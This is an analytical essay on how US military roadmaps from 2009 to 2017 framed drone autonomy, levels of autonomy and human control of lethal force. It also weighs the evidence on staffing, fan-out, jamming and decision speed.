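Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had objected to single scales before the Board did, and Sheridan was among them. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four kinds of function: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer could automate each to a different degree. The truck-hunting drone would score fairly high on analysis, because it flags trucks by itself, and low on choosing to fire.

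Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and colleagues (2013) put the objection more bluntly in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. The first myth they list is that autonomy has only one dimension. They separate a machine's ability to look after itself from its freedom from outside control. A single number could hide the difference between the two, as when a commander forbids a drone to land by itself although it can, or carelessly leaves a drone unsupervised when it cannot cope.

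The second myth the paper lists is that levels give roadmaps a useful scientific basis. The Defense Science Board made nearly the same criticism of levels. The two documents largely represent one school of thought, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. David Woods, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote three of the works the Board cited.

A single scale is also a poor fit for a mission that changes over time, because functions start, stop and overlap, and the best person or program for each may change. Software can reasonably do nearly everything while a drone circles over an empty road, but the operator may want to take over both the camera and the flying when a truck appears beside a school. The department had partly conceded this problem in 2011 when it proposed sliding autonomy.

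The remaining objection is that scales of autonomy mislead people about staffing, because readers tend to assume that each step up removes some human work. Bradshaw and colleagues called it a myth that machines simply substitute for people. When software takes over a task, someone has to set up the software, check it, understand what it is doing and step in when it fails. This new work often comes at a bad moment. Commanders may also use the time saved to demand more. The Board similarly warned that a new capability tempts decision-makers to run the system close to its limits.

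The Predator figures only partly support this. The extra analysts were there because the drones collected more data, and a camera without autonomy would also have produced video for someone to watch. The jump from 20 patrols to 85 is a better example of growing demand, though demand would probably have grown anyway because of the war.

Autonomy can still reduce the number of people needed to operate drones. The Defense Science Board described small drones that took two soldiers to operate, one to fly and one to watch the video. It thought existing software could let one part-time operator handle several. The operator would name an area and a type of object, and the software would plan the flight and raise an alert when it found something. The reduction would come from automating the flying, the searching and the alerts together, because with an autopilot alone a soldier would still have to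 watch the video.

### The case for keeping levels

Almost nobody could repeat the Board's framework from memory, and levels are much easier to explain. In 2011 the department could describe its policy on armed drones as level 1 for engagement decisions, and a member of Congress could grasp that in a minute. The recent proposal for six levels of spacecraft autonomy had a similar purpose.

Levels also let officials roughly compare programs, though the comparison is only as good as the scale. An official who can fund only one of two robots may need a ranking, which the three views and five trade-offs do not produce. Levels are useful to designers too. In *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018), Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, argued that the degree of automation remains a basic design choice.

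A third argument for levels is that lawyers and diplomats need something to refer to. They do, but a definition without levels may be enough. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe a definition that came out of United Nations expert talks this year. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, when no operator intervenes. The US definition of an autonomous weapon system also depends on selecting and engaging targets. Both definitions name functions rather than levels, as the Board would have wanted.

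Lundgren and Wood nevertheless include levels as an option. In a draft dated 3 November 2026, they argue that no single definition can serve every purpose. Their base definition is a machine-based weapon system that, if it works properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Users add details as needed. One optional phrase is "with autonomy of level n", and another lists the functions to which that level applies. Others cover whether the weapon targets people or objects, whether it can move, and whether it operates in a swarm.

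A definition of this kind might describe the Phalanx gun as a machine-based weapon against objects, with level 3 autonomy in finding, tracking and engaging them, which is far more informative than "a level 3 weapon". Lundgren and Wood want the definition to include the functions because the risks differ between them. They are much less worried by a machine that tracks a target a person has identified than by one that finds a target and hands it to a person to track.

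Lundgren and Wood's proposal addresses the Board's complaint that one number cannot describe a whole vehicle, but it does not settle what the number means. They leave "n" open and ask whoever writes the definition to explain the scale. Two governments could therefore agree on "level 3" and mean different things, unless they also agreed on a table defining the levels.

The Board and the defenders of levels partly have different uses in mind. The Board was advising people who design and buy machines, who need to know how the work fits together. A lawyer may only want to know who decides to fire, and a level for that one function can describe that reasonably well.

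### What took the table's place

The next joint roadmap, covering FY2013-2038, omitted the four-level table. Its list of tables has only two entries, one for funding and one for an exercise that combined manned and unmanned systems.

In that edition, however, the Department of Defense still wrote that "various levels of autonomy" determine how much and how often people must intervene, without saying what the levels were. It also reported that a Navy advisory committee was studying how technology could achieve "various levels of autonomous operations". It considered the relevant question to be which "activities or functions" suited which level of automation, a view that partly matched the Board's position.

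The autonomy chapter replaces the table with a timeline of three periods: 2013 to 2017, 2017 to 2022, and "beyond 2020". The last two overlap without explanation. The Department of Defense expected technology to move "further along the scale from automatic to autonomous behavior" over time, so the chapter still presents autonomy as a series of steps, but with dates instead of definitions.

The chapter also includes a chart from an Army research programme that the Board might have preferred. It sorts a ground robot's abilities under five verbs: think, look, move, talk and work. Under "talk", the robot should be able to explain its own behaviour and ask for guidance. The chart lists the obstacles to each ability and does not give the robot an overall grade.

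The new edition's autonomy chapter does not mention the Board, and its reference list omits the 2012 study, though it includes two other Board documents, a 2001 report on training and the terms of reference for a study of future technology. The Board could still plausibly have influenced the edition, which came out about 17 months after the study, because it had addressed the study to the under secretary in charge of acquisition, whose office produced the roadmap. Another possible reason for dropping the table is that the department no longer needed it to state policy on armed systems. The department had issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the roadmap refers readers to it for that policy.

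In the FY2017-2042 edition, the Department of Defense included a table called "Comprehensive Roadmap for Autonomy" in a chapter that covers artificial intelligence, efficiency, trust and weapons. The department made human-machine collaboration a separate theme and called it "the ultimate objective", which is close to what the Board had asked for. But when the department explained how it chose its themes, it credited technology trends, its own current initiatives and a 2016 joint concept for robotics, and mentioned neither the Board nor the old levels.

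The Board's influence on the department's definitions is clearer. The department later distinguished automated from autonomous systems by whether the rules allow deviation, using almost the same words as the Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). The study also separated autonomy "at rest", such as planning software, from autonomy "in motion", such as robots and vehicles. Those categories describe where the software operates, and neither ranks above the other.

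## What did the American roadmaps say about reducing human decisions?

Besides ranking machines, the American plans stated, sometimes quite bluntly, which decisions people were expected to give up. The five most important plans are the Air Force's Flight Plan of 2009, its 2014 replacement, and the Integrated Roadmaps for FY2011-2036, FY2013-2038 and FY2017-2042. The Air Force plans covered its own aircraft, while the Integrated Roadmaps covered every service, so a change of tone between two plans may only reflect a change of author.

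### From "in the loop" to "on the loop"

The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) contains the oldest and boldest wording. Michael Donley, the civilian head of the Air Force, and General Norton Schwartz, its chief of staff, signed the plan. One of the plan's ten starting assumptions was that good command links would let a "man on the loop" supervise drones (p. 14).

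The planners expected that humans would increasingly "no longer be 'in the loop'", approving actions, "but rather 'on the loop'", monitoring how machines carried out "certain decisions" (p. 41). They did not say which decisions. They also expected artificial intelligence to let drones make combat decisions, within legal and policy limits, "without necessarily requiring human input".

The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan, 2009–2047* predicted that by 2047 technology could cut the observe-orient-decide-act cycle to "micro or nano-seconds". A human supervisor would be too slow to veto a decision at that speed, and could intervene only if the action that followed was slow enough to cancel, such as a long flight to the target.

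The U.S. Air Force wrote that authority to let machines kill was "contingent upon political and military leaders resolving legal and ethical questions" (p. 41). The questions it listed were whether machines should have this ability at all, in what circumstances commanders should use it, who is responsible for mistakes, and what limits should apply. It wanted answers soon, so that policy would guide the technology. It was particularly wary of nuclear strikes by drones, which it thought might become technically feasible before anyone had developed the safeguards.

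If the leaders said yes, commanders would set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase of a mission, much as they set rules of engagement for troops. A commander might, for example, let a drone jam enemy radars on its own but not drop a bomb. People would watch the mission and could override the machine or change its level of autonomy "instantaneously".

The plan's early steps were much more modest. By the last quarter of fiscal 2010, the Air Force wanted one pilot and four sensor operators to control up to four Predators or Reapers at once during "benign operations" (p. 55). It expected this to cut the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40% (p. 42). Four aircraft with a pilot and a sensor operator each need eight people, so a crew of five would be a 37.5% reduction, close to that estimate. The change would remove three pilots but keep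 a sensor operator for each aircraft.

For the 2020s and later, the planners described a medium-sized drone that would take off, land and fly to its station by itself. Operators would direct it on the way without having to control it. In a later version, several of these aircraft would cooperate on "lethal and non-lethal missions at the command of a single pilot" (p. 39).

The last phase, "Path Toward Full Autonomy", ran from fiscal 2025 to 2047. Its list of technologies puts "automatic target engagement" just after automatic refuelling and maintenance, and before hypersonic flight (p. 50). The planners expected "a revolution in the roles of humans in air warfare". They again made this conditional, "assuming legal and policy decisions allow", and again wrote that people would be able to change the level of autonomy.

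The Air Force also wanted to keep crewed aircraft, and possibly drones with an optional cockpit, so that it could still threaten important targets if an enemy cut the radio links to its drones or the country lacked "the political will to use autonomous strikes" (p. 46).

### The source of the "gradually reducing" sentence

In a much-quoted passage on page 3 of the FY2011-2036 roadmap, the Department of Defense envisioned unmanned systems working smoothly with manned ones while "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making required" for the unmanned part of the force.

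The sentence appears in a short vision statement set apart from the running text at the opening of chapter 2. Section 2.2, "DoD's Vision" (page 5), does not contain it and covers effectiveness, speed, cost and open technical standards instead.

At least one later paper, from a 2021 conference, wrongly credits the sentence to the FY2013-2038 edition. That edition also has a section called "DoD Vision", on page 1, but the aims it lists, such as protecting the homeland and operating in every domain, do not include reducing human control. The department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, between the two editions, so the wrong date makes it appear that the department announced the aim a year after adopting that policy, when it actually did so a year before.

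Read strictly, the word "required" means that the department wanted machines that needed less human control, though commanders could still choose to keep more. A drone that can land itself, for example, requires less control even if its crew still watches the landing and can cancel it. But the sentence doesn't distinguish between landing an aircraft and firing a missile, so a reader has to look for that distinction elsewhere in the document.

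In the autonomy chapter, the Department of Defense first called "reduced reliance on human operators and analysts" the goal of autonomy, then offered the alternative of letting the operator "work the mission" instead of "work the system" (p. 46). These goals could lead to different designs, because the first calls for fewer people, while the second could leave the same number in place, with less time spent on flying and more on deciding what to do.

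The department saw "huge opportunities for reducing the degree of human involvement" in handling intelligence (p. 48). In the near term, software might detect changes in a scene, recognise faces in video, and pick out key words or particular voices in intercepted communications (p. 49). It would then direct an analyst's attention to what it had found.

The department's plans for teams of machines went further, describing vehicles that would coordinate with one another "to achieve common goals without human oversight". It wrote that this trend would "continue to reduce the human role in the system" (p. 49). People would make broad decisions for a team instead of directly controlling each vehicle. One possible benefit was "faster, more synchronized fire and maneuver". "Fire" here means shooting, so the passage is probably about more than navigation.

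In the same chapter, the department warned that taking autonomy too far could cause "a loss of human attention to vital oversight" where the consequences might be lethal, and could weaken command over parts of the force (p. 45). Its example of something a machine might handle badly was volcanic ash, because nobody can reliably predict at the start of an eruption which airspace will become dangerous.

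In the fictional scenes at the front of the roadmap, machines generally do the routine work and watch for threats, while people decide how to respond. During the clean-up off Alaska, ground robots work around the clock with people "serving solely in a monitoring function" (p. 8). But when the drone tethered to the submarine runs low on power, commanders choose between moving a relay aircraft, saving the drone and sacrificing it. In another scene, off West Africa, an underwater drone spots a remote-controlled welding machine near an oil pipeline, judges it a possible threat and sends an alert. Analysts ashore recognise the machine as stolen, and their headquarters sends troops and a crewed boat (pp. 9-10).

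### The promise about lethal force

The department set its clearest limit on page 50, where it wrote that "for the foreseeable future" decisions to use force and choices of individual targets would be "retained under human control in unmanned systems".

The promise does not cover finding, identifying or ranking targets, and the chapter had just proposed software for some of that work. It also has no end date. The roadmap looked 25 years ahead, so a reader could reasonably take "foreseeable" to mean until 2036, but the department may only have been describing its current policy.

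In the next edition, FY2013-2038, the Department of Defense repeated the sentences leading up to the promise almost word for word but left out the level numbers. It wrote that current armed unmanned systems used lethal force "only in a fully human-operated context for engagement decisions" (p. 24). It then replaced the promise with a statement that it would "continue to carefully consider the implications of autonomy in weapon systems".

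The roadmap used the phrase "continue to carefully consider" on pages 15 and 16, and on page 16 it referred to Directive 3000.09 for its policy on armed systems. Page 24 added that the directive required a policy review before formal development of weapons that would use autonomy in a novel way. The department had replaced a statement about who would decide to fire with a description of how it would approve new weapons.

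Requiring a review is a weaker promise, because a review can end in approval. In practice it may have been a stronger constraint, since the directive bound the department's own officials and the roadmap did not. In that passage, the department stopped predicting that humans would keep making lethal decisions, but the omission is not evidence that it had decided to hand those decisions over.

### What machines would do after 2013

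In its FY2013-2038 roadmap, the Department of Defense described the general direction as a move towards systems "able to make decisions and react without human interaction" (p. 15). Its main example was much more modest. Most of its drones could already land with very little help, though a person could still cancel the landing or send the aircraft around again. The department wrote that this reduced the person's direct input to "one of supervision" (p. 16).

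In the schedule's first period, 2013 to 2017, the Navy was working on a ground vehicle that could plan its own route while carrying supplies, and on handling drones on a ship's deck (pp. 68-69). For 2017 to 2022, the department suggested that one crew might manage several Air Force drones in transit.

The plans for Marine Corps robots in that second period were more ambitious. They included a "wingman" capable of "human-like tactical behaviors" and support for rifle squads, "including tactical decision making while in enemy contact" (p. 71). The department did not say whether this meant decisions such as where to take cover, or also whom to shoot.

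For the period "beyond 2020", the roadmap described teams of machines "operating autonomously to conduct operations in contested environments", and ground robots with "independent and cooperative decision making" (p. 72). The same page also called for notices to operators so that they could monitor a system's sensors or weapons and override them, which meant that even the most independent machines in the chapter were to be supervised.

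In this edition, the department said it wanted to "take the 'man' out of unmanned" (p. 25). The slogan is less radical than it sounds, because the rest of the paragraph is about the cost of personnel. A drone that needed fewer mechanics would serve the department's aim even if a person approved every shot.

The chapter on weapons describes one system that was changed to give people more control. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a small loitering weapon that could search for mobile targets and destroy them by itself. According to the Department of Defense, recent changes to the concept had added "man-in-the-loop functionality" (p. 78), so that a controller could redirect the weapon or abort its attack. Strictly speaking, this puts the controller on the loop rather than in it.

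In the edition's fictional scene, set in 2020, people remain in charge of the attack. A country called Norachi is trying to sell material for weapons of mass destruction. Software analyses the surveillance data and flags unusual activity, American leaders draw the conclusions, and the United Nations authorises an interception. Crewed aircraft then lead the strike, while drones relay messages, carry out jamming and support the attack (pp. 12-13).

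### The Air Force replaces its Flight Plan

The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* replaced the Flight Plan on 17 February 2014. RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft, the service's term for its larger drones, and the new name emphasizes the pilot. The planners described their task as balancing the Flight Plan's ambitions with "the reality of constrained resources" (p. iii).

They also described the role of people differently, concluding after some examples that autonomy "does not replace humans but rather changes the way humans do tasks" (p. 39). One example was the computer that keeps a modern fighter stable, because no pilot can react fast enough to do so. Another was software that could search surveillance data and "nominate potential targets", leaving people to interpret the results and decide. The conclusion is sound for these two examples, but neither involves a machine deciding to attack.

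In the near term, the U.S. Air Force would let one crew control several aircraft only with a high level of autonomy, "no lethal effects and a permissive environment", meaning airspace without serious opposition (p. 40). The targets also had to be immobile, and the mission could not involve watching what people were doing, so a crew could watch four bridges but not follow four suspects.

The planners then returned to the question the Flight Plan had left open. They wrote that, technologically, there was "future potential for autonomous systems to independently select and attack targets", but that the Air Force and the department would first have to address "the legal, moral, and ethical concerns" and consider minimum safeguards.

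This is close to the 2009 position, but the Flight Plan put automatic target engagement in a phase running from fiscal 2025 to 2047, whereas this passage gives no date for independent attacks. In the 2009 plan, the fast machine of the 2040s would "perceive and act". In 2014, the planners expected autonomy within 25 years to speed up the decision cycle "to provide critical information to decision makers" (p. 41), so the machine would still be extremely fast but someone else would make the decision.

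The planners still expected that, over the next 15 to 20 years, drones would accompany crewed aircraft as "loyal wingmen", attack enemy air defences and carry additional weapons for "the shooter" (p. 40). They did not make clear who would approve shots fired by the wingman itself.

### The armed wingman in FY2017-2042

The latest joint edition described the armed wingman's role more clearly than before. In it, the department wrote that it did not have an autonomous weapon that could search for, select and engage targets without input from an operator. It expected that an armed machine working alongside people could eventually do most of the work of identifying and tracking targets, ranking threats by urgency and assessing damage after an attack. The operator could then concentrate on the threat and on the decision to engage it.

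The wingman would leave the engagement decision to a person, as the department had promised in 2011, but would do nearly all the work surrounding that decision. The department's 2011 proposal was for software that would alert an analyst to possible threats. The wingman would also rank them, and an operator with ten seconds to decide would probably look at the top of the list.

### The five plans compared

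The table summarises what each plan proposed to hand over, when, and what it kept for people.

| Plan | Functions for machines | Dates given | Reserved to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Plan (2009) | Take-off, landing and transit; later refuelling, maintenance, swarming and target engagement | Several aircraft per pilot by late fiscal 2010; target engagement in fiscal 2025-2047 | Deciding whether to permit lethal machine decisions; setting the level of autonomy; overriding the machine |
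| FY2011-2036 | Routine operation; first look at video and intercepts; coordination within teams | "Near-term" for intelligence; in the chapter's summary, "initially" and "ultimately" | Using lethal force and choosing individual targets, "for the foreseeable future" |
| FY2013-2038 | Deck handling, supply runs and transit; later tactical behaviour and teamwork in contested areas | 2013-2017, 2017-2022 and "beyond 2020" | Engagement decisions in current armed systems; monitoring and override; policy review of novel weapons |
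| RPA Vector (2014) | Sorting data and nominating targets; transit of several aircraft; later, wingman missions | Near term for data and transit; 15-20 years for wingmen; no date for independent attack | Lethal missions in the near term; resolving legal, moral and ethical concerns before any independent attack |
| FY2017-2042 | Most of the work of identifying, tracking and prioritising targets | Within a 25-year plan | The decision to engage |

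The roadmaps give the firmest dates for transit and landing, which engineers already knew how to automate, and the vaguest for anything involving weapons. The Flight Plan is the exception, though its window for automatic target engagement is 22 years wide.

### A plan to remove people, or to divide the work?

These documents can be read as a steady plan to remove people from war, and plenty of their wording supports that reading. The Air Force expected people to move from "in" to "on" the loop and described a path to "full autonomy". In 2011 the Defense Department wanted less human control and decision-making, and wrote about teams without human oversight. Two years later it described a general move towards machines that could decide and react alone. In 2014 the Air Force still regarded independent attack as technically possible.

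The roadmaps do not show a steady removal of people, because the last column of the table does not get shorter from one edition to the next. The oldest plan has the most explicit timetable for automatic attack, and the Air Force gave no date for it in the replacement plan. The department's promise about lethal force disappeared from the relevant passage in 2013, but the human decision to engage returned in the latest edition.

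The other reading is that the planners wanted machines to do the flying and the analysis while people kept the decision to use force. The strongest support is in the FY2011-2036 edition, where proposals to automate video analysis come just before the promise about lethal force. The examples in the RPA Vector, the ban on lethal effects when one crew controls several aircraft, and the armed wingman of FY2017-2042 also fit this reading. Most of the near-term projects were for landing, transit, moving supplies and sorting data.

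But none of these plans permanently ruled out letting machines make the engagement decision. The 2011 promise covered only "the foreseeable future", and the 2013 statement described only "current" armed systems. The Air Force treated the legal and ethical issues as questions to resolve first, which suggests that it could imagine going ahead afterwards.

The two readings lead to different results when a drone loses its radio link. Suppose an enemy jams the link to an armed drone that is hunting for mobile missile launchers, and the drone's software then recognises a launcher that no person has seen. The drone must hold its fire if people are to keep the engagement decision, but it may attack if the aim is to remove them from it.

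The Flight Plan's answer depended on whether leaders had authorised autonomous strikes, and crewed aircraft were the fallback. In 2011 the Department of Defense listed enemy jamming as a condition in which autonomy would be useful (p. 45), but under its promise this drone could not have chosen the launcher itself. In 2013 the Department only listed rules of engagement for lost links among the concerns developers still had to address (p. 73). The U.S. Air Force wrote in 2014 that a drone might "continue on mission" after losing communications (p. 40), but did not say whether the mission could include an attack.

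The division of work therefore better describes what the planners scheduled, especially for the first ten years of each plan. It describes the later years poorly, because the planners expected machines to be capable of attacking alone by then but mostly left open whether they would be allowed to. The planners could hardly have settled that question in a roadmap, since, as the U.S. Air Force acknowledged in 2009, the decision belonged to political and military leaders.

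## Why do planners want fewer human decisions, and does the evidence support them?

Planners say that handing decisions to machines would reduce staffing, keep drones working when an enemy jams the radio link, speed up decisions and lower costs. The staffing argument holds up fairly well for pilots, but pilots made up only about a tenth of the Air Force's planned drone workforce. The war in Ukraine has greatly strengthened the argument about jamming, though mainly for letting machines steer rather than choose targets. The arguments about speed and cost rest more on reasoning than on measurement.

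The Department of Defense gave all four reasons on page 45 of its FY2011-2036 roadmap. Danger to crews is a familiar argument for using unmanned systems, but not for reducing human decisions, because remote control already takes crews out of danger and leaves them every decision.

### Twenty-seven pilots for one patrol

In 2011 the Air Force was working towards 65 drone patrols, which the Department of Defense reported would take 1,750 pilots (p. 44), or about 27 per patrol. Each patrol keeps a drone over an area around the clock. Four or five pilots working 40-hour weeks could keep one seat occupied for all 168 hours of the week. The other 22 or so presumably covered take-offs and landings, flights to and from the area, training, leave and desk jobs.

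Demand for drone patrols had risen quickly, and the Air Force went from flying 5 Predator and Reaper patrols in 2004 to 38 in 2009, according to *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047*, a briefing that accompanied the plan (Deptula, 2009). Budgets limited how many people the services could add, so planners looked for ways to fly more drones with the same pilots.

Their main proposal was multi-aircraft control, in which one pilot flies several drones. The briefing compared three ways of running 50 patrols:

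| Arrangement | Who flies | Pilots | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot per drone (2011) | Ten pilots per patrol, plus 70 for seven drones in transit | 570 | None |
| Multi-aircraft control (2012) | Five pilots per patrol, with no extra pilots for transit | 250 | 56% |
| Half the patrols automated (no date) | 125 pilots for 25 patrols, and 25 to monitor the rest | 150 | 74% |

(The slide prints 64% for the last arrangement, but going from 570 pilots to 150 is a cut of 74%.)

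Under multi-aircraft control, each control station would handle two patrols and one drone in transit. Its pilot could fly up to four aircraft, leaving some spare capacity for a surge.

Deptula started from ten pilots per patrol, far below the 27 in the roadmap. His figure probably leaves out instructors, launch crews and staff officers, whose jobs multi-aircraft control would not necessarily remove. If so, the real percentage saving would be smaller than 56%.

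The briefing used a container port as its model. A conventional port had four operators per crane, while an automated one had a single operator for six cranes, a 24-fold gain. The comparison is generous to military automation because port operators know where their containers are, while military operators may have to find targets that an enemy is hiding.

### An ideal of zero

Pentagon researchers set a more extreme target in June 2011. *Autonomy PSC Roadmap Brief* (Junker, 2011), a briefing to the department's science and technology leaders, gave the optimum number of supporting humans as "Zero".

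The same slide still left people to decide what the mission was. It separated two relationships between people and machines. In one, the human supported the machine, for example by steering it or watching its instruments, and the ideal number of people doing this was zero. In the other, the machine supported the human, and the goal was to reduce human control to "defining mission", with a machine that understood what the person intended.

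An operator who approves strikes is harder to classify. The operator makes a decision for the commander, which is a reason to keep the job, but is also one of the people the machine needs before it can act, which is a reason to eliminate it.

Junker also gave nearer-term targets. By 2016, command and control of a notional 100-square-mile area was to require half the staff. By 2018, a 1,000-square-mile area was to require no increase in supporting staff. If "no increase" meant the 2016 level, staff per square mile would fall to one-twentieth of the original number.

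The briefing argued, in part, that the volume of surveillance data was pushing analysis "beyond human scale", and that the number of domains and the shortage of time were doing the same to decisions. It also listed misplaced trust as a problem, because operators could trust autonomy too much or too little.

### How many vehicles can one person control?

Researchers call the number of vehicles one person can control "fan-out". They usually calculate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can do its job acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

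*Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Suppose a drone can operate unattended for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. During those ten minutes the operator can attend to five other drones for two minutes each, so one operator can handle six drones in total.

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* treats neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy, and fan-out as one way to measure the attention a robot demands. The drone in the example takes two minutes out of every twelve, or a sixth of the operator's time.

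A designer can raise fan-out by making the drone more independent or by shortening the time an operator spends on each interaction. Doubling the neglect time to 20 minutes gives a fan-out of 11, and so does halving the interaction time to one minute. A better interface can therefore reduce the number of operators needed by as much as greater autonomy can.

The "+ 1" assumes that a vehicle keeps working while the operator attends to it. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) compares a car, which is nearly always moving while someone steers it, with a factory robot, which stands idle while someone sets it up. If the drone in the example did nothing useful during the two minutes the operator spent on it, the "+ 1" would disappear and the answer would be five.

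The formula also assumes that drones ask for help one at a time. In practice two of them may find trucks in the same minute, and one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time to the interaction time:

*Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

If each drone in the example waits three minutes on average, the operator can control three drones instead of six. A drone waits while the operator is busy with other drones, is recalling what it was doing, or has not noticed that it is in trouble.

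In simulations with several identical drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that the time drones spent waiting for the operator reduced the number one person was predicted to control by up to 67%. Most of this reduction came from problems the operator had not noticed. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. The six drones predicted above would fall to about two with the 67% reduction and about four with the 36% reduction.

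Waiting time also grows with the number of drones, so a planner can't calculate the answer from a fixed waiting time. Someone has to simulate the whole team or test it.

Other simulations suggest that the basic fan-out formula can underestimate how many robots one operator can usefully supervise. In *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, simulated robots surveyed an area much faster when the operator used a better scheduling rule than first come, first served. The maximum useful team was always at least as large as the fan-out estimate.

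The two findings are compatible because they concern different limits. A seventh drone may get some more work done by using moments when the operator would otherwise be idle, even though every drone now waits longer. The extra work is worth the longer waits when the drones are mapping fields, but not when a waiting drone might lose a target or fly into a hill.

For armed drones, fan-out changes sharply during a mission. A drone circling an empty road might need one minute of attention in every 20 minutes, for a fan-out of about 20. If a truck appears and the operator has to watch it continuously before deciding whether to strike, neglect time falls to zero and fan-out falls to one. The formula therefore supports the Air Force's early plan to limit multi-aircraft control to transit and other quiet flying, but gives little support for one person making several engagement decisions at once.

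### What happened when people tried it

Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated search robots. They first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They put a robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The measured times were consistently too high.

Videotapes showed that users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end. Users also gave the robots shorter journeys than they could manage, because they did not trust the robots with small obstacles. A manufacturer's figure for how long a drone can run unattended may similarly mislead a planner, because operators may intervene sooner.

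Olsen and Wood then switched to measuring how long each robot stayed active between commands. To estimate fan-out, they gave users far more robots than they could handle and counted how many were active on average. They compared robots that differed in intelligence but had the same controls. The formula described much of what happened, but interaction time varied. Users with more robots spent more time choosing which one to help and remembering what it was doing, while smarter robots took over some of the problem-solving.

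They also found that adding robots may not help even when a person has enough attention to control them all. If one robot can reach a target as fast as three, the other two add nothing.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the largest field trials in a programme called OFFSET. Its teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns at Army training sites. In the final exercise, in November 2021, one team's commander supervised more than 100 robots. The commander gave orders to groups, such as to watch a building, and software assigned robots and planned their routes.

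Julie Adams and two colleagues estimated the commander's workload during that exercise. Their estimates repeatedly crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. The researchers concluded that one person could deploy a swarm of 100 robots of mixed types on realistic missions.

That number is far above anything in the fan-out examples because the commander was not attending to each robot in turn. A better comparison might be the number of groups and tasks. The trial was also a demonstration by people who had developed the system and knew it well. It showed that one person could direct a swarm, but not that one person could properly judge 100 possible targets. (People who mainly monitor machines make errors of their own.)

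The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit was using swarm software in combat, usually with three drones at a time, and that a mission took three people instead of nine. That is two-thirds fewer people, but still one person per drone.

### Were staff saved or moved?

Most of the people in a drone force do not fly anything. In the 2009 Flight Plan, the U.S. Air Force estimated the workforce it would need for its planned patrols and its small drones (p. 28):

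| Job | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | 5,500 | 36% |
| Staff who process and analyse the data | 5,300 | 34% |
| Pilots | 1,650 | 11% |
| Sensor operators | 1,440 | 9% |
| Mission intelligence coordinators | 900 | 6% |
| Small-drone operators | 680 | 4% |

These figures add up to 15,470, which the Air Force rounded to nearly 15,000. Multi-aircraft control was supposed to save 320 pilots, about 2% of that total. Even cutting the 1,650 pilots by 56% would shrink the workforce by only 6%. At the plan's launch, General Fraser called the aircraft unmanned in name only, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*.

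Multi-aircraft control doesn't reduce the work of mechanics, who have the same number of aircraft to repair. If commanders used the spare pilots to fly more patrols, the service would need more mechanics and probably more analysts, so the total workforce would grow even though each drone needed fewer pilots.

Software could do the work of more people in analysis. General James Cartwright, then the second-highest officer in the US military, complained in 2010 that an analyst "stares at Death TV for hours on end" waiting for something to move. But the Department of Defense reported that the services stored most video without fully analysing it (pp. 48-49). Analysts who no longer had to watch for movement would have plenty of stored footage to examine, so the military may get more intelligence rather than need fewer analysts.

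Some savings can also come from how a service counts its staff. Contractors did 75% of the flight-line maintenance on Predators and Reapers in the U.S. Air Force's main combat command, and all of it in its special operations command. The Air Force noted that contractors do not count towards its authorised number of personnel (p. 29). Moving a job to a contractor therefore lowers the official headcount even though a person still does the work.

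The evidence therefore supports the claim much better for pilots and operators than for staff in general. The Defense Science Board was probably right that the true value of unmanned systems lies in extending what people can do rather than directly replacing them.

### When the link fails

A remotely controlled drone needs a radio link to receive commands and send back video. An enemy can jam that link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver can't pick out the signal. A drone that can make its own decisions can keep going without commands. The Department of Defense made the same argument for caves and deep water, where radio barely works even without jamming.

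Autonomy can also reduce how much data a drone has to transmit. Surveillance video uses roughly ten times as much bandwidth as the commands that control the aircraft. If the drone processes the video onboard, it can send a short report instead of continuous video.

However, jamming can still affect a drone that doesn't depend on commands. The U.S. Air Force warned that its drones relied heavily on GPS, whose weak signal an enemy could also jam (p. 46). Without GPS, a drone that can choose its own route still needs a way to find its position, perhaps by comparing the ground below with a stored map.

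When the plans came out, there was little combat experience to test this argument. The Defense Science Board observed in 2012 that most American experience with drones had come in places where nobody challenged US control of the air.

Ukraine has since supplied that experience. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strike drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

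The finding applies mainly to the last part of the flight. Typically the operator picks a target and decides to engage it while the link still works, and the software then keeps the drone aimed at the target through the jamming.

Russia and Ukraine also keep a person involved throughout some missions by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable adds weight, can snag and limits range, so it is unsuitable for an aircraft searching for targets hundreds of kilometres away. Jamming is a stronger reason to let machines decide whether to attack on those longer missions than on any others, because a target may appear after the last contact with a human.

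### Faster decisions

Machines can shorten the decision cycle by detecting events sooner and comparing options faster. A force that completes its cycle first can act while the enemy is still responding to an earlier situation. The U.S. Air Force compared future drones to a chess master playing merely proficient opponents (p. 41).

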